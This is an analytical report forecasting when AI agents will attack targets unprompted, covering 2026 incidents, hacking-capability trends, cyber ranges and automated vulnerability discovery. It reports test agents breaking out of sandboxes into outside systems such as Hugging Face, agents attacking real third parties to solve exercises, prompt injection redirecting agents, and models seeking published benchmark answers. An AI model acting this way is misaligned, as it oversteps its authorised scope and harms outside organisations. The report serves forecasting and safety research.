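# Forecasting when AI agents will find and attack targets unprompted

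## What counts as an unprompted attack

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it acts over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write programs, fill in spreadsheets and look for security holes. Criminals and spies use them to break into computers. In 2026 agents also broke into the systems of several real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Those break-ins raised the question of when agents will find and attack targets unprompted.

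The word "unprompted" has no single meaning. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, used it for attacks by its own test agents on real people and organisations, as Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reported. AISI had given the agents a hacking exercise, so they had been told to attack something, but nobody had told them to attack those people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains their actions as attempts to solve the exercise. The agents did not go looking for victims for reasons of their own, as the word "unprompted" may suggest.

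### How an attack proceeds

Suppose an attacker wants the customer records of a regional bank. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, gathering information about possible targets and their weak points, such as which programs the bank's public servers run and which employees' passwords have leaked. Next, the attacker looks for a flaw, a mistake in a program or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Exploiting the flaw gives the attacker access to a first machine, often an unimportant one. The attacker then uses passwords and digital keys found on each machine to log in to the next, until the records are within reach. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides a 2025 operation into much the same phases, from target selection to data collection.

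Some flaws are harder to find than others. Attackers often use flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, because many owners are slow to install the fix. A zero-day is a flaw the maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists and even careful owners are exposed.

Researchers measure how far agents get through these stages in prepared exercises. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps, so it is more like the bank. Public AI products usually come with cyber classifiers, which are filters that developers run beside a model to block dangerous security requests or actions. Testers often switch these off to measure what the model can do without them.

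### Four degrees of direction

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report what they find, and the two sides agree beforehand which systems are in scope. Older hacking tools fit this arrangement well because the operator enters a target and the tool runs a known set of actions against it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that an agent gets an abstract goal and a broad set of tools, and works out the actions itself. The target can then come from the person, from the task, or in principle from neither.

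In a named-target attack, a person chooses the target and the agent carries out some or all of the attack. For example, a gang might tell its agent to break into a particular hospital chain and steal the patient files.

In delegated target choice, the operator gives the agent a goal and lets it choose the victim. For example, a gang tells an agent to make money by extortion, and the agent scans thousands of small firms and chooses a dental supplier with a neglected server.

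In an out-of-scope attack, an agent carries out an attack its user didn't want because it helps complete a legitimate task. For example, an accountant might ask an agent to reconcile a year of invoices, and the agent might break into a supplier's website to fetch an invoice that is behind a login page.

A self-initiated attack serves no task the agent was given. For example, an agent might finish its work on invoices, keep running, and break into a university's computers, which are unrelated to anything it was asked to do.

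Attacks in which people name the target are well documented. Anthropic estimates that the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used AI for 80–90% of the work. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a July 2026 extortion attack in which people picked the victim and set up the equipment, and a language model directed the rest, from the first break-in to the ransom demand. This division of labour seems typical. In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the results.

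The best public candidate for delegated target choice is "hackerbot-claw", an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, Robinson (2026) described an automated campaign that searched public projects for badly configured automation and attacked the weak ones. Its targets between 21 and 28 February 2026 included Microsoft and DataDog projects, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* reported that the account claimed to have scanned about 47,000 projects and called itself an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. This is probably a case of delegated target choice, but it is unproven because the account's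 description of itself could be false and Robinson's warning does not establish who ran the account or what instructions they gave it.

Out-of-scope attacks have happened repeatedly. OpenAI found that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, after inferring that it might hold solutions to their exercises. AISI's agents targeted real people for a similar reason. Anthropic (2026) reported four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems, the earliest in January 2026. All of these attacks took place during hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off, so they are weak evidence about the accountant's agent. A smaller episode in May 2026 is slightly better evidence. An OpenAI agent that could not open the files for a spreadsheet task tried unsuccessfully to get online by attacking an internal software server.

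Nobody has yet documented a self-initiated attack. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or greater severity. The search covered only one company, and its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed cases. But OpenAI and AISI also attribute their agents' actions to the exercises. Of the other kinds of attack, those on named targets began in 2025 at the latest, out-of-scope attacks in January 2026 at the latest, and attacks with delegated choice probably in February 2026.

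The borders between these degrees are less clear than the invented examples suggest. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to leave third parties alone. "Out of scope" in those cases means outside what the testers had in mind, which is a fair standard for a capable assistant but harder to apply than a written boundary. Broad tasks are also hard to classify. If someone tells an agent to earn as much money as it can, nearly any theft serves the task, so hardly anything the agent does could count as self-initiated. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Happe and colleagues give the example of a web page that makes a visiting agent attack another site. The agent's user would not expect the attack, but a person did choose the target, so this is a named-target attack carried out with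 someone else's agent.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Testers measure it with CTF tasks and cyber ranges, usually with safeguards reduced. Propensity is how often a model does something in a given situation without being told to. Opportunity is what the model's surroundings allow, for example through internet access, accessible passwords or disabled filters.

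Measuring propensity requires a different kind of test, in which the model could misbehave but nobody asks it to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests whether models sabotage research unasked. In a test closer to the present subject, Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These percentages apply only to that exercise and don't show how often the same models would attack somebody during routine work such as sorting invoices.

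As bookkeeping, the factors multiply:

expected successful attacks = number of runs × share of runs with an opportunity × propensity × capability

Two hypothetical models each complete 100,000 runs, and every run offers an opportunity to attack. The first model attacks in one run out of 10,000 and succeeds 60% of the time, so it attacks 10 times and breaks in 6 times. The second attacks in one run out of 20 but succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, so it attacks 5,000 times and breaks in 5 times. Someone who counted only break-ins would rate the two about equally dangerous. But if the second model had the first one's skill and still attacked as often, it would break in 3,000 times. If only one run in a hundred offered an opportunity, the number of break-ins would drop to 30.

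Opportunity seems to explain much of what happened in 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) summed up the AISI case as a government institute accidentally attacking other organisations with the safety filters turned off, emphasising the set-up. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and found that the cyber classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents.

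But opportunity does not explain why only some models took it. AISI ran seven models with the internet open and the filters off. Its counts imply that Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five in none of their 44. The comparison is rough because some of the exercises had faulty instructions, and weaker models may have lacked the skill to get that far. Still, the simplest explanation for the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is that Mythos 5 is more prone to act against outsiders.

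The factors also affect one another, which multiplying them doesn't show. OpenAI's agents had no open route to the internet and made one by exploiting a zero-day, so their capability created the opportunity. Greater capability could also make transgressive solutions less likely. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards such solutions, and a more capable model should meet fewer tasks that it cannot solve honestly.

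### Three questions with rules for settling them

So that forecasts can be checked afterwards, the questions below all concern events between 1 January and 31 December 2027. "Unauthorised access" means that the agent read, changed or ran something on a system without the system owner's permission. Using a stranger's leaked password counts, but a failed attempt to gain access does not.

1. Delegated target choice: will an agent gain unauthorised access to an organisation that it picked itself while pursuing a criminal goal? Yes, if a court record, or an investigator who has seen the agent's instructions and logs, establishes that the operator supplied neither the victim's name nor a list containing it.
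2. Out-of-scope attack in ordinary use: will an agent in a product open to customers, with its normal safeguards on and a task unrelated to security, gain unauthorised access to a system belonging to an organisation other than its user's? Yes, if the developer or a government agency confirms the access and publishes the substance of the task.
3. Self-initiated attack: will an agent gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system although no task it was given is served by doing so? Yes, only if investigators independent of the developer reach that conclusion from the full record.

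Evidence may arrive until 31 December 2028. We allow the extra year because disclosure is slow even when a company is looking for incidents. For example, Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, after an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

Victims cannot settle the third question alone. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose it was until OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Public incident databases are also of limited help. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records, in an AI-generated summary, that Claude models gained unauthorised access and attributes this to misconfigured tests. An entry like this can show that an event took place, but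 not what the agent was trying to achieve.

An outside investigation with access to the logs is the better model. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own account traces related behaviour back to May. A one-week window would be too narrow for the third question, because the instruction that explains an attack may fall outside it. Anthropic's later agreement with METR, which includes transcripts from beyond the period of its incidents, is closer to what is needed to answer that question.

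To show that no task called for an attack, investigators would need everything the agent had read: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, saved notes, messages from other agents, and any web page that might have carried hidden commands. In a test or training run, they would also need the scoring rule, to check whether the attack could have raised the score. If the attack began after the agent had delivered its work, that would be some evidence that the task did not call for it.

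Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts and changed the evidence available to them. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Researchers could use the same method to test whether the task was driving the attacks, by removing it or marking it as complete and checking whether the attacks stop.

The model's own explanation should carry little weight. In July 2026 Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. After further analysis, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

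A rule this strict will miss some self-initiated attacks. Someone running a downloaded model on a private machine may keep no logs, or have good reason to destroy them, and the third question would then resolve to "no" even if the model had started the attack itself. A "no" at the end of 2028 would mean only that nobody had been able to prove such an attack.

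## The measured trend on capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks

All three questions about 2027 are about successful break-ins, so the answers depend partly on capability. Researchers have tested the hacking skills of models released as far back as 2019.

The share of exercises that a model solves is a poor way to follow progress over several years, because testers can raise or lower it by choosing easier or harder exercises. Many researchers prefer the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%.

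### How testers build a time horizon

METR, one of the two groups that examined the Hugging Face case, devised the method for software engineering. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied it to hacking. Testers first time human experts on each task or estimate how long an expert would take. They then run the model on every task, record which ones it completes, and fit a curve that gives its probability of success at any task length. The horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50% or 80%.

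The curve comes from psychometrics, where exam designers use it to compare students who sat different exams:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the student's ability, β is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how steeply the chance of success drops as questions get harder. METR's insight was that human time can stand in for difficulty, on a logarithmic scale. If a human expert needs time t for a task, and h is the length of task that the model solves half the time, the formula becomes:

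P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a)

On this scale, the step from one minute to two counts for as much as the step from four hours to eight.

Take a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a equal to 1. The formula gives it a 92% chance on a five-minute task, 80% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 8% on a 12-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is always the shorter of the two, because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and anyone who wants more reliability has to settle for shorter tasks. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the general rule:

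80% horizon = h × 0.25^(1/a)

With a steeper curve (a = 2), the 80% horizon is half of h, and with a shallower one (a = 0.6), it is about a tenth of h. A reader can't compare "16 minutes" in one study with "three hours" in another without knowing which threshold each study used.

The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in two minutes or take all night.

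### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to the institute's "narrow" suite, a set of self-contained tasks in skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI uses the 80% threshold and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

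AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in late 2024.

After a year, the projected horizon is about twice as long if the doubling time is 4.7 months rather than 8. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, twelve months of growth gives about 45 minutes with an 8-month doubling time and about 94 minutes with a 4.7-month one.

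Newer models did far better than either figure in less than twelve months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared around the same time. Six tasks in AISI's suite take a human expert between 8 and 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

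If this means an 80% horizon of at least eight hours, the horizon is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's, which is nearly five doublings in about seven months. On the faster trend, it would have doubled fewer than two times, reaching about 45 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the jump, because AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places Sonnet 4.5 below the frontier of its time. Even so, AISI found that both new models were well above both of its trends, and said it could not yet tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

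Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, found a similar doubling rate for the period before that jump. It tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours when they could use two million tokens per task.

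The Lyptus study grew out of a hobby project by Peters, a software engineer, who combined five sets of exercises with a total of 552 tasks. These ranged from commands that an expert types in a second to a competition problem that took the fastest human team 25 hours. Peters found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Each model tried each task once, with at most 25 tool calls on the harder ones, and most of the human times were AI-assisted estimates. In a later note, Peters cited these weaknesses as the reason for a follow-up with repeated runs and paid experts. *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters's grant report, describes how the work led to the founding of Lyptus.

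The five-month doubling time in the first study and the 5.7 months in the second cover different periods, so their similarity doesn't confirm either figure. Peters's five months applies to 2019–2025, and over nearly the same period Lyptus found 9.8 months. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the oldest models. Lyptus put the horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at 30 seconds, while a five-month doubling time that ends at six minutes in 2025 implies well under a second.

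The horizons themselves don't match either. Going from six minutes in June 2025 to three hours in February 2026 would require 30-fold growth in eight months, which is faster than either study's trend. Most of that gap probably comes from the set-up, since Peters gave models very few tool calls and measured them against the fastest teams in elite competitions. Putting horizons from different studies on one chart is therefore a mistake. Growth rates within a single study are more trustworthy, at least for recent models. Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months and AISI's of 4.7 are close to the 4.2 months AISI calculates from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. A doubling time of four to six months between 2024 and February 2026 is well supported.

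### Exercises that became too easy

When a model solves nearly every task, the data cannot show where its success rate drops to 80%, so the upper end of the horizon estimate is almost arbitrary. AISI's estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have this problem even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon at all.

Success rates have also risen on other collections of capture-the-flag tasks. CyBench contains 40 problems from professional competitions. Peters cites a success rate of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of them in November 2025. A few months later, Mythos became the first model to complete them all, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, saw frontier models' success rate on its expert-level challenges rise from almost zero in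 mid-2025 to 60% by late autumn, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* gives the saturation of many single-task benchmarks as a reason to test whole operations instead. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also concludes that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation.

In spring 2026, even the best models did not always succeed at AISI's hardest tasks. The top of the institute's four difficulty levels is meant for people with ten or more years of experience, and no model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives figures from a later round: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4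 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All current frontier models had solved all the basic tasks by February 2026.

GPT-5.5 could solve all six of the longest tasks, yet it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks. If the expert tasks belong to the same suite, as they appear to, then the ones it failed take humans less than eight hours. Human completion time is evidently only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

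### Attacks on simulated networks

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, whereas the theft of the bank's customer records needed many steps in the right order. AISI built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether agents can carry out such a sequence. The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. To steal data from a protected internal database, the agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take a program apart to see how it works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

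*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, which testers group into nine milestones. Agents therefore get partial credit, so testers can see progress long before any model completes the range. The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

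AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on the hardest so far.

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | No complete run; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 runs |
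| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | No complete run |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No complete run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The two rows for Mythos Preview on each range show how much a model can change without getting a new name. The first version got stuck in the office part of the Cooling Tower network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. The later version completed the range. Forecasters who count only product launches would miss an improvement like this.

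By summer 2026, The Last Ones had become nearly as easy for the best models as the capture-the-flag tasks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did best and Claude Mythos 5 came second, with both nearly completing the simulation.

That makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy informative. The designers planted no route to the goal there, whereas in the two older ranges they had placed flaws for the agent to find in a fixed order. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, which AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps, as the network of a fictional research company. The company's office, management and research systems are separate. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. The agent starts with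 a connection to the network but no password, and must take administrative control of the research systems.

The two GPT-6 models received only this objective. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

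AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and told the agents to attack, so the results describe capability and not propensity. They do weaken one reassuring explanation for the small number of unprompted attacks so far, that agents can only break into badly neglected systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the design of Zero Energy, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

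### Networks that do not fight back

The two older ranges had no defenders, and an agent lost nothing by setting off alarms. Zero Energy is better protected, but nobody responded to its alarms either. Zorz lists other ways it was easier to attack than a real network. AISI had turned off one of the stronger Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake let the agents reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to require. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

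Agents have quickly taken over other undefended ranges too. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an agent attacked a simulated technology company with about 20 machines. Without opposition, it gained full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered, and its better session took 4 hours and 11 minutes. The network had weak and reused passwords, as well as traces of an earlier intrusion. Such traces may help an agent considerably. RAND observed one model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress.

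Defenders who respond could change these results a great deal. A 15.4-hour run inside a company's network gives security staff plenty of time to notice unusual logins and disconnect a machine, if they are watching. Many companies have nobody watching from Friday evening to Saturday morning, which is long enough for such a run. RAND recommends tests with active defenders for this reason, and AISI has announced ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Until AISI publishes results from those ranges, its completion rates are best read as success rates against organisations that don't react, which include many small ones. Tests on real software, such as ExploitGym, and on live networks are less artificial in some ways, but each has its own limits.

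### What a larger budget buys

An agent's success also depends on how many tokens its operator lets it use. For years this hardly mattered, because models got stuck early and a larger budget didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that this changed with the models of November 2025, which benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

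Each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds between five and six points. The next five or six points would take another 50 million tokens, and the five or six after that another 100 million. Even so, an attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is little by the standards of organised crime.

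On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Lyptus saw the same effect on time horizons. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it was given ten million tokens instead of two million. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, an increase that large would otherwise take about ten months, so the published trend, which is based on tight token budgets, understates what a patient attacker can do today.

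Testers keep the token budget fixed so they can compare models over time. A low limit distorts that comparison if it affects some models more than others, and newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. A trend measured at 2.5 million tokens therefore probably understates how fast capability has grown for people who can afford more.

### How much weight the trend can bear

The token limit makes the measured trend look too slow, but errors in the human times could distort it in either direction. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. If the estimates are all too high by the same factor, every horizon is too long but the doubling time is unchanged. It changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. For example, if the estimates are right for 15-minute tasks but the tasks listed at eight hours really take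 four, progress from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would be four doublings instead of five, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would become 5.9. Such an error is quite possible, because AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks.

There are also only six of those tasks, and a different six might have included one that Mythos Preview could not solve, which would have made its estimated horizon much shorter. The choice of models seems to matter less. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

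Some exercises may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores. Peters considered this nearly certain for the public collections. The problem should be smaller for AISI's tasks, which are private. Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions several times, and had to restrict their internet access. OpenAI's agents were also looking for solutions to their exercise when they broke into Hugging Face.

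None of these problems eliminates the growth. A doubling time of 5.9 months instead of 4.7 would still mean a fourfold increase in a year. The trend is much less reliable as a guide to attacks far longer than any that testers have tried. According to Just Security's summary, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy extrapolates current trends and concludes that agents able to do the work of tens of experienced hackers over several months could be feasible before the end of the decade. The report also warns about the limits of this extrapolation.

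A rough calculation gives a similar date. Ten people working for three months put in about 4,800 hours. Reaching that length from a horizon of eight hours in spring 2026 would take a little over nine doublings, which would last until late 2029 at 4.7 months each or until 2032 at 8 months each. But 4,800 hours is 400 times the length of the longest task in AISI's suite, and a campaign of that size also differs in kind from a long exercise. The hackers divide the work among themselves, stay hidden for weeks, and adapt when defenders discover part of what they are doing, and no published horizon measures these abilities.

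A forecast for 2027 doesn't need such a long extrapolation. Breaking into one poorly defended organisation takes hours of expert-level work, not months, and the best models had reached that level on AISI's ranges by spring 2026.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best models run on their developers' computers, where the developers can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer cannot take it back. If only closed models could carry out serious attacks, a handful of companies could do a lot to prevent them. The lag between closed and open models is therefore an estimate of how long this would remain true once closed models became capable of such attacks.

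The most recent estimate is from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI. As of 16 October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability and performed as well as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier.

Earlier estimates are close to this. AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on narrow tasks, but on the ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. Lyptus put the lag at 5.7 months.

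It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025 to 4–7 months for the 2026 models, which suggested that it was. Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of the 4–7 month range, but it comes from different tests, and a two-month difference between methods means little. The difference AISI found between narrow tasks and simulated networks may matter more. Open-weight models are furthest behind on long attacks, although AISI considers that evidence weaker because it has only a few simulated networks.

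Cost will deter few people. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19, though it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If a lag of 6–7 months persists, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would appear around the middle of 2027, halfway through the period that the three questions cover. This estimate holds only if open-weight developers can reproduce the large jumps of 2026 as quickly as they reproduced the earlier, smaller ones. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, it warned that its results could not show whether open-weight developers would match even Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that quickly.

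## Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software

The solver of a capture-the-flag task knows there is a flaw to find because the designer planted one. In real software, an agent that finds nothing after hours of reading cannot tell whether it missed a flaw or the program has none. When something does look wrong, the agent has to judge whether it is a real flaw or harmless. Even a real flaw may only let an outsider crash the program, which would not help an attacker who wants a bank's customer records.

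Attacking an unknown flaw involves three steps. Discovery means spotting the mistake. Confirmation means showing that it is real, usually with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program misbehave. Exploitation means turning the misbehaviour into something an attacker wants, such as the power to run commands on the machine. Agents are furthest along in discovery. They can confirm some kinds of flaw almost perfectly with ordinary software tools. Exploitation is still the hardest step, but the models of 2026 improved most at it.

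Programmers have automated part of the search for decades, mainly by fuzzing, or feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Language models can also read the code. In late 2024 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version was released. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which contestants' systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and 18 real ones.

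### Anthropic's search with Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 the yield was far larger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched open-source software for flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed container with no internet connection, and asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the most promising. Each agent read the code, guessed at possible flaws, ran the program to test its guesses, and either wrote a report or concluded that there were none. A final agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and mattered.

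Anthropic says it found thousands of serious flaws this way, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most of its detailed examples are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool detects when this happens, so false positives are rare. Anthropic sent 112 reports from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and all of them described real flaws.

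Severity is harder to check. Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%. The claim of thousands of serious flaws depends on the unreviewed reports being as reliable. Outsiders could not check most of the flaws in April, because over 99% had no fix yet and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so it can later prove it had them.

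These results also provide little evidence about flaws that don't corrupt memory, such as a website showing one customer another customer's invoices. No tool flags these flaws, and the agent has to work out what the programmers intended.

A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old bug that would let an outsider crash a machine over the network, but not break into it.

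We can't calculate a success rate from this because nobody knows how many flaws OpenBSD still has. To compare models, Anthropic runs each once on roughly 7,000 entry points, places where outside data enters a program, and grades the worst crash from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6's highest grade was level 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

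The jump in exploitation was even larger. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview still fails on some targets. For example, it found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' machines apart, but could not build a working exploit.

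### Benchmarks built from old flaws

Researchers who want to measure a model's success rate test it on flaws that people have already found and fixed, but its training data may include the answers.

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 such flaws from 188 projects. In its main test, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the source code from before the repair, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. It passes if the input crashes the program before the repair but not after. This mostly tests whether the agent can confirm a flaw, because the description tells it what to look for. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) put the best result at 28.9%, which newer models have since exceeded.

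The pass rule also lets in some false positives. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that a crash that disappears after the repair may come from a different bug than the one described. Finding that bug is a real discovery, but not the one the testers meant to score. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks in which agents must find the flaw themselves, trigger it and repair it. The projects have a median of about 613,000 lines of code.

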